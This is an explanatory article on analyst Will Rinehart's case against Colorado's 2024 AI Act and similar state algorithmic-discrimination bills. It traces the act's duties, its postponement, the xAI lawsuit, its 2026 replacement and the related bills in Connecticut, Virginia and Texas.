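# Will Rinehart on the Colorado AI Act and State Algorithmic-Discrimination Bills

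## What the Colorado AI Act required and what became of it

The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first comprehensive US state law on AI systems that companies use to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. Colorado enacted it in May 2024, postponed it once, and replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before its requirements took effect. Will Rinehart, a technology-policy analyst, was among those who argued that states should not pass such laws.

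Rinehart is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. *William Rinehart*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, lists earlier posts at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, the American Action Forum, TechFreedom and the International Center itself. He also wrote Techne, a technology newsletter for the online magazine The Dispatch.

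Four texts carry most of his case:

- Rinehart's *The Lurking Dangers in State-Level AI Regulation*, dated 24 June 2024, is the only one that treats Colorado at length. It also ran in Techne, as The Dispatch's *How Gun-Shy Legislators Could Hamper AI*.
- Rinehart's *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, dated 3 February 2025, concerns bills in Texas and Virginia.
- Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting*, dated 4 February 2025, takes an argument for delay from finance theory.
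- Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, dated 19 March 2025, works mainly from California's privacy rules and mentions Colorado's law in a single sentence.

### Which systems the act covered

Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees buys a résumé-screening tool that scores each application, and a hiring manager interviews the applicants with the highest scores. A chain of definitions in the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* determines whether the act covers this tool.

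A "consequential decision" is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets something, or on its cost or terms, in any of eight areas: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Hiring counts. An AI system is "high-risk" if it makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor is something that an AI system generates, that assists in making the decision, and that can alter its outcome. The applicant's score meets all three conditions, even though a person makes the final choice. The bar is fairly low, because nobody has to show that the score changed an outcome, only that it could have.

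The act excluded systems meant for a narrow procedural task, probably including a program that only converts résumés to a common file format. It also excluded ordinary technologies such as calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and databases, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) thought that critics might find the list of technologies redundant and that the sponsor had probably added it for clarity and to prevent complaints that the act was too broad.

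The harm at issue was "algorithmic discrimination," meaning any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of their age, color, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status or another protected trait. The word "impact" matters because, under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if its effects are unequal. Suppose the Denver company's tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and women end up at the bottom of the list more often than men, though nobody intended it. Rice and colleagues concluded that the act appeared to cover both this kind of disparate impact and intentional discrimination.

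They also thought the word "unlawful" might show that the sponsor wanted to confirm that existing civil rights law applies to AI rather than extend it. If that reading is right, the act prohibited little that was not already illegal, and its new element was the precautions it required firms to take before any harm occurred. The definition expressly excluded a firm's testing of its own system for bias, the use of a system to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and anything done by a private club that is not in fact open to the public.

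### What the seller and the employer had to do

The act divided its duties between the "developer", here the firm that builds and sells the tool, and the "deployer", here the Denver company.

The developer had to give its customer documentation covering the tool's purpose, its foreseeable uses and known harmful ones, a high-level summary of its training data, its limitations, how it had been tested for performance and discrimination, and how a person should monitor it in use. The developer also had to supply, as far as feasible, what the customer needed for its own impact assessment, and to post a public summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned from its own testing or a credible customer report that the tool had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer. Trade secrets were exempt. Rice and colleagues reported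 that industry groups particularly disliked the 90-day rule because developers are poorly placed to see how their customers' systems affect individual applicants.

Anyone who deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination counted as a developer. An employer that retrained a hiring tool it had bought on its own past hires might well have qualified.

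As a deployer, the Denver company had a longer list of duties. It needed a risk management program, which had to be reasonable in light of the company's size and of a recognized standard such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It had to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days after a substantial modification of the tool became available. The assessment had to describe:

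- the tool's purpose, intended uses and benefits;
- any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken against it;
- the categories of data going in and the outputs coming out;
- the metrics for judging performance, and the tool's known limitations;
- what the company told applicants, and how it monitored the tool after deployment.

A company could use one assessment for a set of comparable systems, and an assessment it had done under another law counted if its scope was reasonably similar. The company had to keep these records for at least three years after it last used the system. It also had to conduct a separate review each year to check that the system was not causing discrimination.

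The act did not require any particular statistical test. Rice and colleagues contrasted this with New York City's Local Law 144, whose mandatory audits had drawn criticism for relying on undeveloped standards or the wrong metrics. Civil society groups, however, worried that the Colorado act, by letting firms choose their own measure, would make it too easy for them to declare their systems fair.

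The act required the company to tell applicants, before the decision, that it was using the tool, what the tool was for and whom to contact. A rejected applicant was entitled to the main reasons, including how far and in what way the tool had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The applicant could then correct wrong personal data and appeal, and a person had to review the appeal where technically feasible. For example, if the tool had misread a career break as a dismissal, the applicant could have found out and complained to a person. Governor Jared Polis and Rinehart both counted this human review among the act's costs.

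### Reasonable care and enforcement

Developers and deployers also had a general duty to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Rice and colleagues contrast this with proposals in California and the District of Columbia that would have prohibited algorithmic discrimination outright. Under a duty of care, a biased result alone probably would not make the Denver company liable. An enforcer would have to consider whether the company's precautions were proportionate to the risk and in line with industry standards.

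In a suit by the attorney general, the act created a rebuttable presumption that a developer or deployer had used reasonable care if it had met the act's specific requirements and any rules the attorney general added. The state could still win, but only with evidence that the firm had not used reasonable care. A firm also had a defense if it found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review while following a recognized risk framework, though it had to prove this.

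Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees could have skipped the risk program, the impact assessment and the public website statement if they did not train the system on their own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and gave consumers any comparable impact assessment they had received from the developer. They would still have had to use reasonable care, provide the notices, explain rejections, let people correct their data and offer an appeal. Insurers, banks and some health-care firms had separate exemptions where other rules already covered them.

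Only the attorney general could enforce the act, which treated violations as unfair trade practices. A rejected job applicant could not sue under it but could still sue under existing discrimination law, where the act's presumption of reasonable care would not have helped the employer.

### Where the text came from

According to Rice and colleagues, the Colorado act closely followed Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, the work of State Senator James Maroney, and went beyond it in places, including in the developer's duty to report credible findings of discrimination to the attorney general. Connecticut's bill stalled that spring under a veto threat, so Colorado's became law first.

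The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group linked the two states. *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes Maroney as leading regular video calls where lawmakers of both parties, from nearly every state, learn about AI and work out policy. Fortune (2024) reported that lawmakers from Colorado, Connecticut and Texas appeared together in April 2024 to argue for their bills. Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado Senate majority leader and the act's chief sponsor, said there that people predict that every bill he runs will end the world.

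In late 2024, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an open letter from the group. About sixty legislators from 32 states signed it, including Maroney, Rodriguez and Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican. They wrote that they had worked together since 2022 because they expected Congress not to act. They believed that AI policy should rest on strong privacy law, that people have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them, and that important systems need human oversight. The last two beliefs correspond closely to the notices and appeals in Colorado's act.

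The letter also said that a model bill from one member did not imply endorsement by any other, which matters when critics treat the states' bills as one product. MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025) nonetheless found that the group's members generally agreed on the core of the Colorado and Connecticut texts, and reported plans to introduce such bills in at least a dozen states that year.

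### Postponement, lawsuit and replacement

The act was to apply from 1 February 2026. Its history after passage ran as follows.

- 17 May 2024: Polis signed the act, with a letter that set out his reservations and urged the legislature to improve it.
- May 2025: an attempt to amend it failed. The proposal would have confined algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing anti-discrimination law, a definition that the National Law Review considered much narrower than the one in force.
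- 28 August 2025: Colorado moved the compliance date to 30 June 2026, as Boyle (2025), in *Colorado*, records.
- April 2026: xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, the federal government joined the case, and enforcement stopped.
- 14 May 2026: Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act with effect from 1 January 2027.

Before the lawsuit, a federal executive order of December 2025 had named the act as an example of a state law that would compel AI systems to "produce false results" to avoid unequal treatment or impact, according to LexBlog. The act contained no such instruction, though a firm worried about unequal effects might have adjusted its system's outputs as a precaution. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

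xAI filed its suit on 9 April 2026, arguing that the act was unconstitutional. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, relates that the Justice Department intervened two weeks later, that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and that the court blocked enforcement three days after that. The Foundation counts this as the task force's first win. It was a win in practice, but the state had agreed to stand down before the court acted, so the order reveals little about how a judge would have ruled on the constitutional claims.

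*Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, traces the Act's replacement to a working group that the governor set up in October 2025. The group published a proposal in mid-March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word. xAI sued some weeks after the proposal came out, so the lawsuit can't have prompted it, though it may have sped up the vote.

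### What the 2026 law removed and kept

SB 26-189 dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk management program and the annual impact assessment, which Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* calls three of the old act's most significant obligations. The firm describes four "new" operational duties in their place, but at least one, telling people that they are interacting with AI, was already in the 2024 text. SB 26-189 also removed every reference to algorithmic discrimination, which leaves that problem to existing anti-discrimination law, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon point out.

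The new law applies to "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data to make or guide decisions about people. It keeps the concept of a consequential decision but replaces the substantial-factor test with a requirement that the technology "materially influence" the decision, a phrase highlighted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). An output does so if it has more than a trivial effect on the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending, according to 葉's report for the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026). The law would very likely still cover the Denver company's résumé tool.

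That company no longer has to assess the tool each year or run a program to manage its risks. It must still notify applicants beforehand and keep records. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must explain in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it, and tell the applicant how to ask for "meaningful human review". The applicant may also have wrong data corrected. The seller must still document the tool. DLA Piper (2026) notes that applicants have no right to opt out of the technology altogether, and judges the law's ADMT provisions broader than those of comparable state regulations, though the law is narrower than its predecessor.

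Enforcement stays with the attorney general, and individuals still cannot sue under the law. 葉 reports that until 2030, firms have 60 days to cure a violation unless it is knowing or repeated. When an automated decision breaks existing discrimination law, developers and deployers share liability according to fault. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the law voids contract clauses that would make another firm pay for a party's own discriminatory acts, so the Denver company could not shift that cost to its vendor.

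### Since the summer of 2026

The narrower law has not ended the dispute with the federal government. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reported in July that the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may preempt, or override, even the new version. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, xAI had 28 days from the repeal to amend its complaint to include the new statute. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026), an article in a small trade outlet, described the litigation as continuing in October.

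The attorney general has been writing the rules that the law requires by 1 January 2027. The first draft, dated 11 August, offered both a low and a high threshold for what counts as material influence. An interim draft followed on 6 October, with a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms came into compliance, and Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind anyone. The Chamber also complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of what the rules would cost. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January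 2027 as the law's effective date.

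## Rinehart's objections to the Colorado law and his case for waiting

Rinehart wanted Governor Polis to veto Senate Bill 24-205. Writing in The Dispatch five weeks after the signing, he called it a shame that Polis had not done so, since the governor's own signing letter explained "the problems that plague every AI bill". Rinehart admired Polis, a former technology entrepreneur whom he ranked among the few leaders with a real understanding of technology regulation. Most of what he wrote about the Colorado act is a summary of the letter in five points:

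- the act regulates AI regardless of anyone's intent;
- its compliance regime is complex;
- it creates new reporting duties;
- the consumer's right to appeal means costly human review;
- it will harm innovation and competition, partly by adding to a patchwork of differing state laws.

### Polis's words and Rinehart's

Rinehart's summary of Polis's letter is mostly fair but in places stronger than the original. Polis wrote that laws against discrimination "generally focus on prohibiting intentional discriminatory conduct", according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. Rinehart described a shift away from "focusing solely on" such conduct. Polis also mentioned "narrow exceptions for small deployers", according to Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*. Rinehart left them out and wrote that the rules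 might be particularly hard on small deployers.

Rinehart also quoted only half of the sentence in which Polis worries about the act's effect on "an industry that is fueling critical technological advancements". He omitted the opening clause, which R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* prints. In it, Polis calls the guardrails, the long timeline and the bill's limitations "adequate for me to sign this legislation today". Polis had told reporters that month that the start date left "ample time for any improvements", as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. The two men had worries in common, but Polis thought the legislature could deal with them before 2026. Polis also wanted Congress to take over protecting consumers from AI discrimination, whereas Rinehart preferred to rely on existing agencies and laws.

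Polis went further on 13 June, eleven days before the article appeared, when he joined Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, in an open letter promising to revise the act (State of Colorado 2024). They said they would narrow the definition of AI, move duties from firms that use AI software to firms that develop it, replace advance disclosure with investigation after the fact, and make clear that consumers' appeals go to the attorney general. They also agreed that a state-by-state patchwork "poses significant challenges". The three officials, including the sponsor, had thus conceded much of four of Rinehart's five objections before he published them, but he did not mention this. They conceded nothing on the fifth objection, which concerned intent.

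### Effects without intent

Polis's remark about intent describes only part of American discrimination law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. The requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company had not shown that they predicted performance. The workers did not have to prove a discriminatory motive. Congress wrote this doctrine of disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, though an employer can still defend a practice as job-related and necessary to the business. Rinehart's "solely" is therefore wrong for hiring, though Polis's "generally" is defensible. A résumé tool that marks people down for career gaps could cause legal trouble for the Denver company under law much older than the Colorado act.

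Where existing law requires intent, the act created new liability only if "unlawful" in its definition meant something other than unlawful under that law. Legislators evidently thought this was unsettled, because the failed amendment of May 2025 would have explicitly tied the definition to existing law. Even if the act did not require intent, liability still depended on fault, because the act demanded only reasonable care.

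R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called Polis's point about intent astute but recommended that regulators focus on "actual algorithmic outputs and outcomes". That focus seems to be what Polis was complaining about. The two positions are consistent only if the real objection is about timing. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs a Denver AI company, raised that objection when he asked Colorado Newsline, "Are we shifting from actual discrimination to the risk of discrimination before it happens?" The act did make that shift. Whether it was a mistake depends on how well lawsuits after the fact can catch unintended bias, and a rejected applicant seldom sees how a tool scored anyone else. The Colorado Technology Association, an industry group, made a similar point when it argued against the right of appeal on the grounds that consumers would not know whether a decision resulted from algorithmic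 discrimination. Consumers who do not know this are also unlikely to sue, which is a reason to put some duties on the firm beforehand.

Cerkovnik also feared liability for customers who misused a general-purpose model, such as a bank that fed loan applications into it. The act was less strict on this point than he supposed. The developer's duty of care covered risks from "intended and contracted uses", according to the statutory text reproduced in ACLU of Colorado's *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024), so a developer whose contract ruled out loan screening would probably have had a good defense.

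### Compliance, notices and appeals

Nearly all the duties in the Colorado law applied only to high-risk AI systems. The main exception was the duty to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, which covered systems of any kind, as the lawyers Friel, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) explain in *All Eyes on AI*. Polis and Rinehart, however, both described the law as covering all developers and deployers of AI in Colorado.

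Rinehart singled out small deployers, but the act exempted many of them from its heaviest duties. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital civil-rights group, told The Colorado Sun that this exemption was "way too broad". Small developers had more reason to complain. The act gave them no exemption for size, so a two-person startup selling a hiring tool would have owed its customers the same paperwork as a large vendor. Friel and colleagues point out that small developers might also have had to document where the training data came from for systems they had built before the act passed. Attorney General Phil Weiser asked legislators to exempt startups from assessments, including companies no more than five years old with at most $10 million in capital raised and $5 million in revenue (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025).

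Friel and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation and note that each affected consumer counts separately, so a tool that wrongly scored 1,000 applicants could in theory have cost a firm $20 million. But Scherer thought the enforcement provisions were "very weak", and the ACLU of Colorado listed the presumption of reasonable care and the defense for firms that cure their own violations among the act's main flaws.

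Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, provides the best support for Rinehart on compliance. In 2024 his office testified that the bill contained too few guardrails, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. A year later he told senators that impact assessments can be costly, that many deployers were unprepared for them, and that supervising so many organizations would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. But Colorado's privacy act already imposed some of this burden by requiring detailed yearly risk assessments from companies that profile people using personal data, and Friel and colleagues expected firms to combine these with their impact assessments.

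Weiser was less worried about notices, which Rinehart had called potentially "cumbersome and complex". Weiser suggested that telling people when AI is used in consequential decisions might be an appropriate first step. Federal credit law had long required lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

The act's right to appeal is harder to defend. The Colorado Technology Association objected that people could appeal any decision they disliked "simply because it was adverse", and the text supports this, since an applicant did not have to allege discrimination. The right had only two limits. It was subject to technical feasibility, and a firm could refuse an appeal that was not in the consumer's best interest, for instance where delay might endanger someone's life. Neither limit would have helped an employer much, because a manager can nearly always reread a résumé and the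 delay puts nobody in danger.

The cost of this would have depended on how many people appealed, and Rinehart offered no estimate. As an invented example, if the Denver company rejected 2,000 applicants a year, one in ten appealed and each review took half an hour, appeals would take 100 hours a year. That would be a real but manageable expense for a company of 200 people.

The 2026 law kept the requirements for notices, explanations and human review, although the working group behind it included the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Business representatives therefore accepted the duties Rinehart had singled out, either because they found them bearable or because they had to accept them to get the other duties removed.

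### A patchwork, or California everywhere

In June 2024, when Colorado had the only comprehensive state AI law, Rinehart predicted "a chaotic landscape where compliance becomes a nightmare for developers" if each state wrote its own rules. He gave his best evidence a year later in AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), a piece from his newsletter Exformation. By then, nineteen states had passed their own privacy laws, and a senior executive at a large technology company had told him that the company would be legally defensible but might never be "technically compliant".

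The bills' sponsors, Rodriguez and James Maroney of Connecticut, had also seen the problem. They drafted bills that were meant to be identical and to serve as a framework for other states or Congress. After the veto threat in Connecticut, Rodriguez had to choose between dropping his bill and going ahead alone. The Sum & Substance reports that the Polis administration was among those urging him to settle for a task force. He went ahead, and Colorado became the only state with the law.

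Rinehart later made a different complaint in Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, which appeared after the Senate had dropped a proposed ban on state AI rules. He said that any comprehensive California law "will likely become the de facto national standard" because so many AI companies have their headquarters there and the market is so large. If companies build to California's rules everywhere, they face less of a patchwork, but people in Ohio or Texas live with rules their own legislators never voted on. The patchwork complaint and this one both favor federal legislation, but they can't both fully apply to the same state law, because the more closely firms everywhere follow one state's rules, the less the differences between states matter. In the same article, Rinehart faulted New York's RAISE Act for preferring "checking boxes over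 achieving actual beneficial outcomes", which seems inconsistent with his earlier objection that Colorado regulated outcomes.

### The price of precaution

The five objections reflect a more general argument about when to legislate. Rinehart saw the state bills as applications of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. He quoted the California state senator Scott Wiener, who wanted to apply "hard lessons" from a decade of unchecked technology. Rinehart replied that those lessons came from privacy, where one law can give people a bundle of rights over their data. He thought AI would cause different problems in different industries and that it was better to deal with them there.

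Rinehart began his economic argument with a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. By his account, they showed that even a society with no particular aversion to risk should favor precaution when some outcomes are irreversible, because holding back keeps more choices open. A town that leaves a wetland alone this year can still drain it next year, but it can't easily restore a wetland it has already drained. He contrasted this with a 1994 work by Avinash Dixit (whom he calls Robert) and Robert Pindyck, from which he took the point that delaying a decision also has drawbacks. A rule that delays a useful technology deprives people of the benefits they would have had in the meantime.

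Rinehart's example of pure precaution was a Hawaii bill that would have required developers to prove their systems safe and would have justified regulation "even if the supporting evidence is speculative". He cited the policy analyst Adam Thierer's answer that nobody can prove any technology perfectly safe before using it. This is a good argument against the Hawaii bill, but it mostly doesn't apply to Colorado's act, which let firms deploy a system without permission and required reasonable care rather than proof of safety. The act's supporters also did not regard the harm as speculative, and told The Colorado Sun that AI was already discriminating in background checks, résumé screening and car insurance.

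### The option to regulate later

Economists mostly cite Dixit and Pindyck with the opposite emphasis, to argue that a company often does better to wait until it knows more before making an investment it can't undo. Rinehart took up this argument in February 2025. A "real option" is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. For example, the owner of a drilling lease can drill today or wait to see how the price of oil changes, and the freedom to wait is itself valuable.

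In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart argued that regulators have the same kind of option. People often asked him whether government was keeping up with AI, but he thought the question misleading because a legislature that waits can still act once it sees where problems arise. He drew on the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who wrote that a firm considering a new technology chooses between adopting it now and deferring the decision, never between adopting it and rejecting it for good. While legislators waited, he argued, existing laws would deal with abuses.

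Some invented numbers illustrate when he is right. Suppose a law costs 50 a year and prevents harm worth 100 a year if the harm is real. The harm has a 0.6 probability of being real, and everyone learns the truth after one year. In the first year, the law is worth 0.6 × 100 − 50 = 10 on average. In the second year, a legislature that can act on what it has learned keeps or passes the law only if the harm is real, so the law is worth 0.6 × (100 − 50) = 30 on average.

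| Choice | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law that nobody can repeal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Wait, then pass the law if the harm is real | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Pass the law now, and repeal it if the harm is not real | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Waiting is better than passing a permanent law but worse than passing one that the legislature can repeal. If repeal is possible but uncertain, passing the law now is better than waiting when the chance of repealing a useless law exceeds one half. The result also depends on the likelihood of harm. At a probability of 0.4, waiting yields 20 and the repealable law only 10, so Rinehart's advice to wait would be sound even if laws were easy to repeal.

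The case for waiting also requires the legislature to act if it learns that the harm is real. If it would pass the law only half the time in that situation, waiting is worth 15, less than the permanent law. Evidence about whether the harm is real must also emerge without the law. If it would not, the legislature knows no more in year two than in year one, and waiting is worth just 10. This last condition is doubtful for hiring tools, since the Colorado act's assessments and notices would have produced evidence about bias. *Colorado pumps brakes on AI regulation*, in The Conversation, similarly argues against delay on the grounds that an early, imperfect law can prompt the learning and revision that lead to a better one. Rinehart says little about any of these conditions in his post.

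Rinehart conceded that waiting gives legislators flexibility but leaves companies with uncertainty, and that companies will often accept regulation to end it. He thought this helped explain why Meta supports a federal law on children's use of apps. But he argued that a badly made state law, passed in a hurry to provide certainty, could leave everyone worse off than before.

### Waiting in Colorado

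Colorado's legislature took a course between acting and waiting by passing a law but giving itself about 21 months to change it before it took effect. In the terms of the example, such a law prevents no harm in the first year and costs little apart from preparation, much like waiting. Unlike waiting, it puts a law into effect even if legislators then fail to agree on anything. Rinehart quoted Polis's plea to "significantly improve on this before it takes effect" but did not consider whether the long lead time addressed his worry about acting too soon.

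The legislators twice failed to agree. In May 2025 Weiser recommended delaying the act by a year if they could not fix it in time, arguing that both acting prematurely and not acting carried risks. That August, according to Simon in *Colorado's AI Act*, the legislators met in special session with four competing bills and about 150 lobbyists. Rodriguez's thirteen-page rewrite failed because of a dispute over whether developers and deployers should share liability, so he reduced it to a postponement.

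The legislature undid most of the act within nine months after Simon, who defended it, concluded that it had proved "remarkably difficult to undo". Oduro (2025) judged the situation better in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, which argued that the delay gave the industry another session to weaken or repeal the law. Judging by this one case, a state AI law is easier to reverse than it would have to be for the argument for waiting to hold, at least before the law takes effect and while the federal government is pushing for its removal.

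Colorado's experience over those two years offers less support for the theory of options. Legislators did learn more about the burden on firms, as Weiser's testimony shows. But when Rodriguez explained the narrower bill in Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), he pointed to technology companies' spending and the Trump administration's change of direction, neither of which is evidence about how often hiring tools discriminate. Because the act never took effect, no firm had to produce an assessment under it that might have supplied such evidence.

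Rinehart does not appear to have published anything on the August 2025 postponement or on Senate Bill 26-189, so his view of them has to be inferred. The closest evidence is his June 2025 Exformation piece, which cited Colorado's plans for an overhaul as a sign that states were legislating too fast. He supported a federal moratorium on new state AI laws, though he preferred five years to the proposed ten. The strongest objection he had heard was that a moratorium removes options, and he answered that it trades legislators' flexibility for market certainty. That answer is hard to reconcile with his February post, where keeping that flexibility was the main argument. He could reply that Congress would keep its option to legislate and that states could still enforce their general laws. But any new AI law would then depend on Congress, and the June piece described years of federal gridlock over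 privacy.

By that reasoning, he would probably have preferred the postponement to enforcement, though he would not have liked it much. The delay was too short for anyone to learn a lot, and it left employers in what Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What’s Ahead* (2025) called "compliance limbo", with a new deadline and no way to know which rules would apply when it came. He would presumably have welcomed the end of the annual assessments in 2026, but the replacement is still a single state's AI law.

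## Connecticut, Virginia and Texas: shared bill language and existing law

In February 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that ten other states were considering bills very similar to Colorado's act. Rinehart had followed one such bill, Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, in 2024. In early 2025 he turned to two more, Virginia's House Bill 2094 and the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA, House Bill 1709), which he thought could be bellwethers for other states.

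### One template, four versions

All four texts gave firms duties when an AI system was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The Virginia entries below follow Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*. The Connecticut entries cover the 2025 version of SB 2 and follow MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* (2025) and *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that wanted a stronger bill. The Texas entries rely on descriptions by two opponents, Rinehart and Ball.

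| | Colorado SB 24-205 | Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | Virginia HB 2094 | Texas HB 1709 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers and deployers | Also "integrators," who build AI into products, and developers of general-purpose AI | Developers and deployers, but not for effects on people as employees | Also distributors |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care | Reasonable care | Reasonable care | Reasonable care, including for distributors |
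| Impact assessments | Yearly and after substantial changes | Yearly and after substantial changes | Before first use and before significant updates | One for each use, with updates after substantial changes |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $20,000 per violation | Attorney general | Attorney general, who may allow 45 days to cure; up to $1,000, or $10,000 if willful | Attorney general, plus private suits over banned systems |

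The bills differed most in how they defined a substantial factor. In Colorado, an AI output counted if it assisted a decision and could alter the outcome. Connecticut's 2025 bill required that it actually alter the outcome. Virginia's covered only outputs that a firm used without meaningful human consideration. The Denver company's résumé tool easily met Colorado's test. In Connecticut, an enforcer would have had to show that the score changed the result. In Virginia, if the bill covered job applicants at all, the company could have argued that its manager made the choice. That argument would have been weak for low-scoring applicants whose résumés the manager never opened.

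The multistate working group that linked Colorado and Connecticut had grown to more than 200 legislators from over 45 states by October 2024, according to Future of Privacy Forum (2024), which convened it. MLex reported that Maroney co-chaired the group. Giovanni Capriglione, who wrote TRAIGA, signed its open letter. The evidence for Virginia comes from critics. R Street counts HB 2094 among the bills that the group pushed and says that the first TRAIGA followed the same model. Ball adds that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill. The Forum said it had no part in coordinating the bills, but Ball found it hard to believe that the Forum had been neutral. It had stopped running the group by late February 2025.

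Rinehart criticized the bills without mentioning the group. He traced the Texas and Virginia texts to the European Union's AI Act, and he was largely right about the wording. Ball printed Virginia's exemptions and the European ones side by side. Virginia's list of systems that are not high-risk, which begins with those that "perform a narrow procedural task," follows the European list almost phrase by phrase. EPIC thought that Connecticut's exemptions also came from the AI Act and wanted them removed, because Connecticut has nothing like Europe's data-protection law to back them up. But Shook, Hardy & Bacon point out that Colorado's and Virginia's texts focused much more narrowly than the European law, on discrimination that was already unlawful.

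### The 17 percent figure

Rinehart also wrote that the AI Act's regulatory burden is "known to add 17 percent to the total cost of AI deployment." This is wrong. The number is a forecast from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. After critics of the Act applied it to all AI spending, CEPS researchers published a clarification that same year, explaining that 17 percent was an upper estimate that applied only to high-risk systems and assumed a firm did none of what the Act required as part of its normal business.

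The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. If a company spends a tenth of its AI budget on such systems, even the full 17 percent adds only 1.7 percent to its total AI spending. Ball was more careful than Rinehart and gave 17 percent as the most the Act could add. He put the typical cost at 5 to 15 percent of AI spending, but he may have mistaken the share of high-risk systems for a cost. He fairly pointed out that the study predates ChatGPT and assumed systems with narrow purposes. If companies use one general-purpose model for hundreds of tasks, some of them high-risk, compliance could cost more than anyone estimated in 2021.

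### Maroney's remark and Rinehart's reply

When the Connecticut Senate passed the first SB 2 in April 2024, Maroney told the CT Mirror that "nothing we're doing here today is going to change the world." He said the world was always changing and the bill would help it change for the good. In The Dispatch, Rinehart took this as a sign that legislators increasingly believe AI bills cost little and are worth passing even if flawed. He disagreed on both counts and warned that bad state bills could very possibly stop AI innovation.

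Maroney mentions neither costs nor problems, and his remark reads more like ordinary modesty about what one state can do. Rinehart was answering an attitude he had met elsewhere. Companies were divided over SB 2. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that Microsoft and IBM favored it, while the Consumer Technology Association, most of whose thousand-plus members are small or mid-sized, opposed it. The two very large developers evidently didn't expect the bill to stop them, but smaller firms may have had more to fear. That fits Rinehart's worry about compliance burdens better than his worry about the end of innovation.

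Governor Ned Lamont, whose veto threat stalled the bill, was closer to Rinehart and said he was not convinced that Connecticut should go first.

### Vague terms, distributors and paperwork

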